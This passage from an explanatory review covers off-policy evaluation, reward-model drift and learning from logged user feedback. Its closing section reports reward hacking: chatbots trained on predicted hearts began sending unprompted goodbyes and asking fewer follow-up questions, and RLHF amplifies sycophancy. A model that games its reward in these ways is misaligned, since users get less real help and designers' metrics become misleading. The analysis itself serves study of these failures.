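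Return to the log with 900 records of A and 100 of B, and suppose the classifier is right about A (0.8) but predicts only 0.6 for B. On its own, it would give the new policy a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62. The records of B have an average error of 0.3, so the correction is 100 × 9 × 0.3 / 1,000 = 0.27, and the total is 0.89. The next table repeats the calculation with the default system's probabilities misrecorded as 80% and 20%:

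| | Correct probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting alone | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust, classifier right | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Doubly robust, classifier wrong about B | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the classifier or the probabilities are right. When the classifier is fairly accurate, the estimate tends to vary less than one from importance weighting, since the large weights multiply small errors instead of whole rewards. But the correction for B comes entirely from records of B, so if there are none, the estimate is just the classifier's prediction.

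Designers can also weight the examples when they train the classifier, so that it fits best where the new policy will act. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for a language model that writes summaries, retraining the reward model as the new policy moves away from the old one. The share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. A variant that changed the penalty for departing from an earlier policy reached 67.5%, so the reweighting may account for only about a third of the gain. Another reward model judged the summaries, and people might have judged them differently.

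### Making the log more useful

The most reliable remedy is to have the default system sometimes choose at random. If every action has at least a 5% chance, no weight can exceed 20. Randomising also causes more mistakes. Suppose a gaze interface types the right word 85% of the time, and is then made to pick one of the other seven words at random in 5% of selections. Over 250 selections, the user would see about ten more wrong words, and the log would gain about 12 random choices, fewer than two for each of the seven positions. For a single typist, that is too little data to justify the extra errors. A coding assistant that randomised 1% of a million suggestions would collect 10,000 such records, and few programmers would notice. A gaze interface could limit the errors by randomising only when its two best words are almost equally likely. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would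 collect no data on words that the interface considers unlikely.

Storing the probabilities adds little data to each record, such as eight numbers for eight buttons. A language model already calculates the probability of each fragment of text as it writes, so the system only has to save the values. A designer who didn't save them may still be able to recompute them by running the old model on the logged conversations, if its exact version and settings survive.

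The designer can also keep the new policy close to the default system. The next table uses the same log and varies how often the new policy picks B:

| New policy's share of B | Estimated acceptance rate | Effective number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as default) | 0.81 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 900 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 360 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 123 |

A small change is easy to evaluate but brings little improvement, so the designer can move in steps. The designer can launch the policy that picks B 20% of the time, collect a log with twice as many records of B, and use it to evaluate a larger change. Two other methods also keep the new policy close to the default system. X2T multiplies the classifier's output by the default system's probability, and Bhargava and colleagues subtract a KL penalty when they use their estimates to train a policy. None of these methods will find a good action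 to which the default system gives zero probability.

### Feedback on whole sessions and on text

The examples so far have one action and one reaction, but many systems take a long series of actions before anyone judges the result. The weight of a session is then the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 300 steps is only 10% more likely under the new policy, the session's weight is 1.1³⁰⁰, or more than two trillion, so one session can outweigh all the others combined.

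*Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023, a different team from X2T's) addresses this problem by dividing each final score among the steps that led to it. The method trains a neural network to assign a reward to each step. The rewards in a session must add up to its final score (after discounting later steps), and similar steps should get similar rewards. Standard estimators can then use the rewards as if people had given feedback at every step.

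The researchers tested this with four Parkinson's patients whose brain implants adjusted their stimulation every two seconds. Sessions lasted over ten minutes, and the patient's satisfaction rating made up half of the final score. The method predicted the scores of six policies per patient more accurately than simpler ways of handling the final score. It did not clearly help pick the best policy, because clinicians had already screened out the bad ones and the rest were often similar.

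In a larger test, a tutoring program decided whether students should solve each of 12 problems alone, with hints, or by reading the solution. The log held 1,148 students from four years, and the final score was the improvement between two exams. The researchers estimated how well four new policies would do, then compared the estimates with the results of 140 students in the fifth year. The table compares their method with assigning the whole score to the last step:

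| Estimator | Average error, score on last step | Average error, score divided | Loss from launching the top-ranked policy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Distribution correction | 2.33 | 1.01 | 0.45 → 0.37 |
| Fitted value function | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

(The last two estimators correct for the difference between policies in other ways.) Errors fell in every row, but a designer who launched the policy with the highest estimate would have done no better overall, so more accurate estimates don't always lead to a better choice. We can't tell from this test whether the method improves that choice, because it covered only four policies and the uncertainties in the last column are large.

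Free text creates a similar difficulty in a single step. If a new model writes a certain reply with a probability of one in a thousand, and the old model with a probability of one in a trillion, the reply has a weight of a billion but will almost certainly not be in the log. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) describes a method for choosing a language model's prompts based on users' logged reactions. It reduces the problem by treating a reaction to one sentence as evidence about similar sentences. This again relies on generalisation, which can fail when two similar sentences differ in the one word that matters.

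Bhargava and colleagues reduce the weights differently, for logs in which a person has ranked several replies. The ranking shows which reply the person prefers regardless of the order in which the old model listed them, so the weights can depend only on the set of replies. Seven replies have 5,040 possible orders but form only one set. In simulations, doubly robust estimates with these weights had the smallest errors. The method requires people to rank replies, which they rarely do in ordinary use.

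Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to a small log from a pilot study of a health-coaching chatbot. They collected 280 ratings from seven students and estimated how satisfaction would change if the chatbot always used a tool, such as a web search, or never did. The log did not include the probability of using a tool, so they trained a model to estimate it, and its estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. They capped the weights at 50, used a doubly robust estimate for satisfaction, and corrected for the 20% of turns that users did not rate.

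Always using a tool had the best overall score, 0.30 compared with 0.04 for never using one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The estimates also differed sharply between groups. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered both estimated satisfaction and the objective part of the score. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that designers should report results for each group as well as the average. With only seven students in four groups, however, the average group had fewer than two people, so the apparent harm may reflect one person's ratings. Even a log with many records of every action may lack such records for the users who would react differently.

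## When people and inputs change after the new system goes live

Even a log with many examples of every action can mislead a new system, because it only records people using the old one. After launch, the inputs can change, people can learn new habits, someone else can start using the interface, and people can start to judge the same action by a higher standard.

### Inputs that drift

During a session with the gaze interface, the light changes and people slump in their chairs. New lighting produces images unlike any in the log, so the classifier has to extrapolate, much as it does for rarely logged actions. A change of posture can be worse, because an image that used to mean a look at one button may now mean a look at its neighbour. The log contains many similar images whose labels no longer apply, and adding more of them would make the classifier more confident in the wrong word.

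Designers usually deal with drift by recalibrating periodically. Gao and colleagues point out that this takes time, interrupts the user and requires guessing how often to do it. Calibration can also produce unrepresentative inputs, since a person staring at a known target may behave differently from one composing a sentence. X2T instead updates after every selection, and in the gaze study it kept its accuracy while the default interface became less accurate.

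The gaze study can't show how quickly a log goes out of date, because each participant recorded their log in the same session as the test. In the brain-implant pilot, the log was 8 to 15 days old at the time of the test, and X2T still outperformed an interface that had learned from even older signals. But X2T also kept learning during the test, so we don't know how much the old log contributed.

### People who adapt to the interface

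People change what they do to suit an interface. When the interface is also learning from them, researchers call this co-adaptation. Gao and colleagues tested for it by training and testing X2T on eye images recorded while the same participants used the default interface, with the computer supplying the backspaces. If people had behaved the same way with both interfaces, X2T should have been about as accurate as it was in live use, but it was much less accurate.

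People may have given X2T clearer inputs, which any interface would have classified more easily. To check this, the researchers ran the default interface on the images recorded with X2T. It did worse than X2T, and they conclude that people had adapted to X2T in particular. This check is not very strong, because X2T was the more accurate interface anyway and might have done better on any shared set of images. It would be more informative to compare the default interface's accuracy on images meant for X2T with its accuracy on images meant for itself, but the paper does not do this.

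Participants noticed little change in how well they used the system. When asked whether they had improved, they gave an average rating of 4.42 out of 7 for X2T and 4.08 for the default interface, which is not a significant difference.

If people adapt to the interface they use, logs from the old interface will contain habits that suited it. The default interface's gaze estimates were widely scattered when participants looked at the bottom word, possibly because the eyelids hide more of the eye. Someone who had typed with that interface for months might have learned to exaggerate their downward looks. A classifier pretrained on their log would learn those exaggerated looks and have to relearn once the person stopped exaggerating.

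Co-adaptation also biases any test that replays old inputs towards the interface the person was using at the time, so the test tends to underestimate a new one. The handwriting study used only replayed drawings, so it leaves out any benefit X2T would have gained from writers adapting to it. In the implant pilot, the replayed signals favoured X2T.

### A log from someone else

A new user has no log, and an interface trained on another person's log may not work for them. Gao and colleagues tested this with four randomly chosen writers from the handwriting study. The interface trained on user 1 chose the right character 99.5% of the time for user 1, but only 3.3%, 2.5% and 1.7% of the time for the other three. Random guessing among 27 characters would be right 3.7% of the time. The interfaces trained on users 3 and 4 were also accurate for their own users (97.5% and 99.3%) but failed for everyone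 else. The interface trained on user 2 was right only 46.3% of the time for user 2, and the paper does not explain why.

These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ. The collection has only two drawings of each character from each person, so a run of 1,000 interactions repeats the same 54 drawings about 18 times each, with varying distortion. The high scores may partly reflect recognition of those particular drawings. A network that has seen only one person's two versions of each letter has also had little chance to learn the letter's general features. Other people's data might be much more useful if the designer pooled logs from hundreds of writers and then adjusted the classifier to the new user, but the study did not test this.

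Whether a borrowed log works also depends on what the classifier has to learn. Programmers mostly reject the same errors, such as a stray bracket, which is why the Copilot filter gained so little from information about individual users. A gaze or handwriting classifier has to learn how one person's body produces a signal, so information about the individual matters far more.

### Reactions that depend on the system's usual standard

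The labels themselves can change meaning as a system improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues studied people who trained a program by giving it positive and negative feedback. Earlier methods had assumed that the feedback for an action depends only on the action and the behaviour the person wants to teach. The researchers found that it also depends on how the program currently behaves. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt from a beginner and criticise the same attempt later. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a comparison:

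feedback ≈ value of the action − average value of what the system currently does.

Suppose a user's feedback on a coding assistant's suggestion equals the suggestion's value minus the average value of the suggestions the user is used to. If that average is 0.5, a suggestion worth 0.6 gets +0.1. If a new version raises the average to 0.7, the same suggestion in the same file gets −0.1, but a classifier trained on the old log would still predict approval. This error is hard to detect before launch because the log contains no reactions from people used to the better system.

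How much a change in users matters depends on the kind of reaction the classifier learned from. A wrong word needs correcting however good the interface usually is, so backspacing should be fairly stable. Participants in the gaze study rated how consistently they backspaced mistakes at 5.42 out of 7 with the default interface and 5.83 with X2T. The difference was not significant, though 12 people's reports of their own habits are weak evidence. Chatbot users have no such fixed standard, so an answer that impressed them last year may now look ordinary.

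### How fast one company's reward models went out of date

The clearest measurements of ageing in a deployed product come from Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users talk to invented characters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions. To train them, the company used a reward model that predicts which of two replies is more engaging. Its training labels were the choices of trained annotators, not the reactions of users. (Meta also trained classifiers on users' reactions, such as thumbs-up, but gave them a smaller role.)

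Annotations arrived in dated batches. The researchers trained each new reward model on all the batches so far and tested it on every batch. The table shows how often the models agreed with annotators who had read complete conversations and judged the last reply, where guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Newest batch in training | September 2024 | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
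| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on a batch that closed less than four weeks later. Its accuracy was even lower when annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged the replies as they went. On those comparisons it scored 60.8% on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones, which is close to chance.

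The September model's accuracy dropped at once and then stayed level. This does not look like gradual drift, which would lower accuracy a little further with each batch. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured its own set of preferences, which is plausible because the product kept changing during this period (image generation was added, for example). Part of the drop could also be an artefact, because the paper does not make clear whether the test comparisons from a model's own batches were kept out of its training data. If they weren't, the figures of 72% and above partly measure memorisation.

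Disagreement among annotators also limits how well any model can score. In a separate experiment on replies from user traffic, a model with no training on these preferences matched a single annotator's choice 59% of the time, and training barely changed that. On pairs where three annotators all agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. So a score of 57% on a new batch may be about what a model could get without any preference data, though the two sets of comparisons differ.

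The bottom row of the table is more encouraging, because the December model did as well on the September comparisons as the September model had. Learning from new batches did not make it forget the old ones. The researchers attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. Live reactions have no guidelines, and old and new records can contradict each other.

### Two worlds with the same log

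Cheung and Lyu prove that no method can both fully use the log when it still applies and fully ignore it when it doesn't, without some outside knowledge of how different live use can be from logged use. Their proof considers two possible worlds that produce identical logs.

In this example, users in the log accepted action A 80% of the time and action B 70% of the time, with enough records to make both rates certain. The new system will make a million live choices. The table covers two cases, one where nothing has changed and one where users now accept B 85% of the time. It shows how many acceptances a system would lose in each case compared with always picking the better action. The figures for learning without the log use the earlier formula, (log *T*)/Δ, with constants dropped.

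| World | Live rate of A | Live rate of B | Loss when learning without the log | Loss when always picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80% | 70% | 138 | 0 |
| B became better | 80% | 85% | 276 | 50,000 |

Always picking A saves 138 acceptances if the log still applies, but loses nearly 50,000 extra if it does not. The log is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

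As a compromise, the system could try B a few times as a check. Twenty trials would lose only two acceptances if nothing has changed. But if B's true rate is 85%, there is a 35% chance that users accept it no more than 16 times out of 20, which makes it look no better than A. If the true rate is 70%, there is an 11% chance that they accept it 17 or more times. Either mistake would lose tens of thousands of acceptances if the system never corrected it. More trials would make the check more reliable, but B's new rate could be anything, including 81%. A system that guards against every possibility needs about as many trials as one that has no log.

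Cheung and Lyu prove a general version of this. A method that does much better than ordinary learning in the unchanged world must try B rarely there, say *n* times. They construct a changed world in which B's live reward is higher than in the log by roughly 1/√*n*, just enough to make B the best action. That difference is too small to detect reliably in *n* trials, so the method behaves much the same in both worlds and keeps choosing the wrong action in the changed one. Its loss there is larger than the bound of roughly √*T* that ordinary learning guarantees. A bigger log doesn't help, since the proof holds even for an infinite one.

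The result concerns guarantees that hold in every possible world. Logs may still be a good guide in most cases, and using one may be reasonable, but a designer who uses a log to reduce exploration is assuming something about how much people will change.

### Setting a limit on the mismatch

Cheung and Lyu's own method, MIN-UCB, makes this bet explicit. The designer supplies a number *V* for each action, the largest difference they consider possible between its average reward in the log and in live use. MIN-UCB then calculates two optimistic scores for the action:

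live score = live average + margin for *N* live trials

pooled score = average of all records + margin for *N* + *n* records + *V* × *n*/(*N* + *n*),

where *n* is the number of logged trials. The last term allows for the possibility that the log is wrong by as much as *V*, in proportion to the log's share of the data. MIN-UCB keeps the smaller of the two scores and picks the action whose smaller score is highest. If *V* is large enough to be true, both scores are (with high probability) upper limits on the action's real value, so it is safe to use the tighter one.

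Suppose action B has 2,400 logged trials with a 70% acceptance rate and 100 live trials with 72%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the margin be 2 divided by the square root of the number of records:

| Designer's limit *V* | Live score | Pooled score | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.92 |

If action A has a score of 0.82, a designer who allows for a difference of only 5 percentage points can stop trying action B, but if the designer allows for 30 points, the system keeps exploring as if there were no log.

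When the log and live use match exactly and the designer knows it, every logged trial of a worse action replaces a live one. With possible bias, Cheung and Lyu prove that the *n* logged trials count as only

*n* × max(1 − *ω*/Δ, 0)² trials, where *ω* = *V* + (logged average − live average)

and Δ is the action's live shortfall compared with the best action. They also show that hardly any improvement on this is possible. For a shortfall of 0.1 and a limit of 0.05, the formula gives:

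| Logged rate of the worse action | *ω* | Share of logged trials that count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower than its live rate | 0 | 100% |
| Equal to its live rate | 0.05 | 25% |
| 5 points higher than its live rate | 0.10 | 0% |

Allowing for a 5-point difference as a precaution, when no difference exists, therefore loses three quarters of the log's value, and allowing for 10 points loses all of it. In the top row, a biased log does better than an accurate one because the bias makes a bad action look even worse, which helps the system to drop it.

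In Cheung and Lyu's simulations, with four actions, MIN-UCB performed about as well as ordinary learning when the limit *V* was loose, while methods that always used the log did worse. *V* is hard to find in practice. A company that has launched many versions can compare predictions from earlier logs with what happened next. A gaze typist switching to a second interface for the first time has no such history, so the designer would have to rely on other users' experience or guess. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

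### Learning how much weight to give the old data

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 method, ARROW-CB, appears to do what Cheung and Lyu's theorem rules out. It uses live results to choose how much weight to give the old data, and it is guaranteed to do almost as well as if it had ignored that data, even with no limit on the mismatch.

The two results are compatible because "almost as well" refers to a less demanding standard. ARROW-CB chooses an action at random in a small fixed share of interactions, so it keeps gathering evidence about every action and can detect a misleading log. When that share is set to give the best guarantee, its total loss can grow in proportion to *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* for better methods of ordinary learning. For a million interactions, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000.

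In the unchanged world from the example, the random share would be about 1%, or 10,000 choices. Half of them would go to B, which would lose 500 acceptances. Ordinary learning without any log would lose about 138. So ARROW-CB doesn't beat ordinary learning in the world where the log is good, which is consistent with the theorem.

Old data can still improve ARROW-CB's guarantee in richer problems, where the best action depends on the input and the system has to choose among a huge number of possible policies. In such problems, including X2T's, the log helps to narrow down the policies, and a small amount of random exploration does only modest harm.

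Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 524 classification datasets, turned into simulated bandit problems in which the system learns only whether its chosen label was right. The old data were much smaller than the live data (between 1/3 and 1/184 of their size), and the researchers corrupted them in various ways:

- When the old data were accurate, the best approach was to learn from them alone and never explore. ARROW-CB came next.
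- When the researchers changed a quarter of the old labels to the next class in the list, ARROW-CB with eight weightings did better than every alternative.
- When they changed all the labels in this way, ignoring the old data was best. ARROW-CB was slightly worse, and increasing its random choices from 1.25% to 10% narrowed the gap.

The version with eight weightings did best over ten conditions combined. A version that could only use the old data fully or not at all did worse, so intermediate weightings are useful. The old data included the correct label for every example, so the benefit might take longer to appear with a real log.

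### Logs that are wrong in some respects only

A single limit on the mismatch is crude when only part of the behaviour has changed. If a gaze typist raises their screen, the classifier's vertical estimates will be off, but its horizontal estimates may be as accurate as before. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) analyses this situation for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, where some weights may be the same as in the log while others differ.

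The paper proves that knowing only the total size of the change is not enough to tell whether a loss can be avoided. The proof uses three cases with the same log and the same limit on the total change. In the first, a single action is best throughout, and a system that picks it loses nothing. In the last two, the change shifts the feature that determines which action is best, in opposite directions, and no method can avoid a loss in both. A designer who knows only the total therefore has to prepare for the last two cases even when facing the first.

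The proposed algorithm is like MIN-UCB but has a separate allowance for each direction in feature space. For the raised screen, the designer would set a small allowance for horizontal position and a large one for vertical position. The system would then rely on the log for horizontal position and relearn vertical position from live use.

If the designer can't set the allowances, another version estimates them from the gap between the logged and live estimates, plus a margin for the uncertainty in both. The impossibility result still applies. Early on, when there is little live data, the margin is wide and the log has little influence, even though a log would prevent the most mistakes then. The experiments are simulations with five actions and five features, and in them this version behaved more cautiously than the one with known allowances.

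### Paying for a test of whether something changed

Methods also differ in how well they recover from a misleading start. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared four rules for choosing actions after a small, lopsided log. The rewards were the same in the log and in live use, so the bias came only from the old system's choice of actions. The table gives the average total loss over 200 live interactions:

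| Logged records | Always pick the best-looking action | Optimistic scores | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.9 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of reward weights at random and does what would be best if it were true. Information-directed sampling picks the action with the lowest value of

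(expected loss)² / (information gained + a constant),

so it will accept some loss in return for a useful answer. The choice among the three exploring rules made much less difference than the choice to explore at all. After 20 or 50 logged records, a system that simply followed its pretrained model lost about nine to ten times as much as the optimistic one. With 100 records the log was good enough for every rule to do well, and information-directed sampling was no longer the best.

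Another of Chen's simulations includes an action that is never the best choice but reveals which situation the system is in. After a log of 1,000 records, there is still a 0.66% chance of a rare situation in which the usual action earns 1 less per interaction than the best one. Over 500 interactions, a system that never checks for this situation loses an average of 500 × 0.0066 × 1, or about 3.3. Information-directed sampling used the revealing action once and lost 0.15. The optimistic rule lost 3.31 because the rare situation was too unlikely for it to try the action that would be best there.

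A gaze interface could make a similar check by occasionally asking the person to look at a known word. The selection would type nothing useful, but it would show whether the calibration had slipped. Whether that is worth the interruption depends on how likely a change is and how long the interface would otherwise keep making mistakes. The system knew the probability of a change in the simulation, but a real log can't supply it for changes that happen only after launch.

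### Refreshing the data

The most dependable protection is to keep replacing old reactions with new ones. Jackson and colleagues do this for Cursor's Tab feature, using the 1.5 to 2 hour update cycle described earlier. The reactions are never more than a few hours old, and they come from programmers used to roughly the current standard of suggestions.

Jackson and colleagues considered training a separate classifier to hide suggestions that programmers would probably reject. For example, they cite an outside analysis from 2022, which found that GitHub Copilot used a logistic regression with 11 inputs to block suggestions scoring below 15%. They decided instead to train the suggestion model itself not to produce bad suggestions, using the on-policy method described earlier (a policy gradient).

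They explain the reward with a simplified example in which the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion below that point. Nobody has to train a classifier to estimate *p*, although the model presumably develops an internal estimate. The actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

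The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers gave both models the same opportunities to make suggestions, the number accepted hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely a drop in rejections. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for instance, rejections fell by about 28%. We can't tell how much of this came from the fast updates, since Jackson and colleagues don't compare them with slower ones or with a classifier trained on the same reactions.

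Nie and colleagues at Meta compared fresh and older data directly. In their reinforcement learning, the chatbot receives the beginning of a real conversation, writes the next reply and gets a score from the reward model. They trained two copies of the same chatbot this way, one on conversations users had held with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions, then gave each copy to a randomly chosen group of users. Engagement per active user was 10.6% higher for the chatbot trained on recent conversations, and a measure of how regularly people used the product was 1.6% higher.

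Only the inputs differed between the two copies, so the comparison suggests that training on old conversations can limit a system's performance even when the reward model stays the same. One likely reason is that each version of a chatbot leads people into different conversations, so the old ones do not cover the situations that the new version creates. The paper gives no margin of error for these two figures, and both measure how much people used the product, which can rise without the conversations improving.

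## When the new system is trained to please the classifier

A reward classifier can score actions that nobody has taken yet, so a designer can train a new system to choose actions that score highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the system raises the measured reward without giving people more of what the reward was meant to measure. The classifier's accuracy on the log does little to prevent this, because most logged actions are ordinary, while training steers the system towards the highest-scoring actions, including those the classifier overrates.

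When the classifier is wrong about how people will react, live use can correct it, because people's actual reactions become new training data. But people sometimes react well to something that doesn't help them, and collecting more reactions can't correct this because the new data have the same flaw.

### How training finds overrated actions

Choosing the action with the highest score tends to select one that the classifier overrates, even when its errors are random. Suppose a system chooses among equally good actions, and the classifier's estimates of their acceptance rates have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of eight estimates will be about 7 points too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 16 points too high. A typing interface with eight words limits this overestimate, and the user's next backspace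 lowers the score of an overrated word. A language model has far more replies to choose from, so the overestimate can be larger.

Systematic errors do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a chatbot with three possible replies, whose reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a score for some irrelevant feature. In this version of the example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), only the rarest reply has the feature:

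| Reply | Old system's probability | True acceptance rate | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

Across the old system's replies, the correlation between reward and true acceptance is 0.82, so the reward looks like a good guide. Yet the worst reply has the highest reward. The next table applies the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength *β*:

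| Penalty | Share of reply 3 | Average reward | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 74% |
| *β* = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 82% |
| *β* = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 78% |
| *β* = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 47% |

A little training helps, mainly by replacing reply 2 with reply 1. Further training keeps raising the reward while acceptance falls. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this pattern also appears when designers train directly on preferences or only rank candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model has to be reliable both on existing labels and in the regions that optimisation will lead to.

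Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula for how much training changes any feature of a system's replies. Let *g* be 1 if a reply has the feature and 0 if not. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty,

change in the feature's share = covariance of *g* and exp(*R*/*β*) / average of exp(*R*/*β*),

where both the covariance and the average are over the old system's replies. With a strong penalty, this is roughly the covariance of *g* and the reward *R*, divided by *β*. The formula takes no account of why the feature and the reward go together. A coincidence that did no harm while the classifier only made predictions therefore changes the system's behaviour once the classifier supplies the reward.

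### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI assistant can hold down a reply to add a heart, called a love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts correlated with continued use. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds.

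The researchers built a training set of a million replies, labelled 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise, and oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the set. A language model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the label from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. It had an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 later conversations. The researchers also used it to score the answers of ten earlier chatbot versions to 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts measured in live trials. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the test showed only that the classifier could compare ordinary updates. The researchers also noticed that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

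They then trained three versions of a larger chatbot. All three used a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), both based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in average classifier score | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in hearts in live use | – | +9.7% | +28% |
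| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. A 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 9.7% figure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user may send many.

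The classifier correctly predicted that people would give more hearts. The replies had become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the chatbot had also begun to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version replied with a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

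Users tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The goodbye probably did little to prompt the heart, but a classifier trained on these records can't separate its effect from that of the pleasant conversation before it. Under X2T's multiplication rule, this correlation alone would double the share of replies containing "bye", to about 1.4%.

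Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its goodbyes. But the moderate version already shows more than half of the increase in "bye".

One of two common safeguards already in place was an additional reward for helpfulness. However, the team paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward apparently did not score the replies trained with the hearts reward. Han and colleagues suggest maximising predicted hearts only among replies with a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then be acceptable when the user is leaving, but not when they have just said hello. They leave this for future work, and its success would depend on how well the helpfulness reward identifies helpful replies.

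The other safeguard was a KL penalty, which barely restrains changes in how often a rare phrase appears. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and changing nothing else, gives a KL divergence of about 0.017, far below the maximum of 0.64 that choosing the best of four candidates can produce. A penalty strong enough to stop the goodbyes would also have stopped most improvements. The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights on the hearts reward and judged that the moderate one gave a better balance.

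### Ranking candidates instead of training on the score

Another team at Meta decided not to use such classifiers as a direct reward at all. For the company's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They found four biases in classifiers of this kind:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the concrete answer that follows, so the classifier prefers long answers to questions.
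- **Endings.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common.
- **Type of conversation.** The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can do well by recognising the type of conversation.
- **Earlier turns.** The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed before the latest reply.

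The biases from conversation type and earlier turns should do less harm when a system compares several replies to the same message, because they shift all the scores by similar amounts. The classifier's preferences for long answers and farewells affect the comparison directly.

A failed update also influenced the decision. Version 12 of the chatbot was trained mainly on the reward model that predicts annotators' choices. On conversations from users, this model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than the 50% to 65% of successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live trial, activity per engaged user dropped by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between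 the two win rates, as a warning. The three later versions stayed within this limit and engagement recovered, but one failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold.

The team therefore uses the classifiers that predict continuing and thumbs-up only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. Existing models write several replies to a message, and the highest-ranked one becomes a training example if its score is high enough, so the ranking still affects the next model.

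Shapira and colleagues prove that ranking amplifies correlations too. If a system picks the best of *n* candidates, then

change in the feature's share = *n* × covariance of *g* and *q*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *q* is the proportion of the old system's replies that score no higher than the given one. Ranking four candidates once could raise the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to at most 2.8%. That limit offers little protection, since Meta's aggressive version reached the same share.

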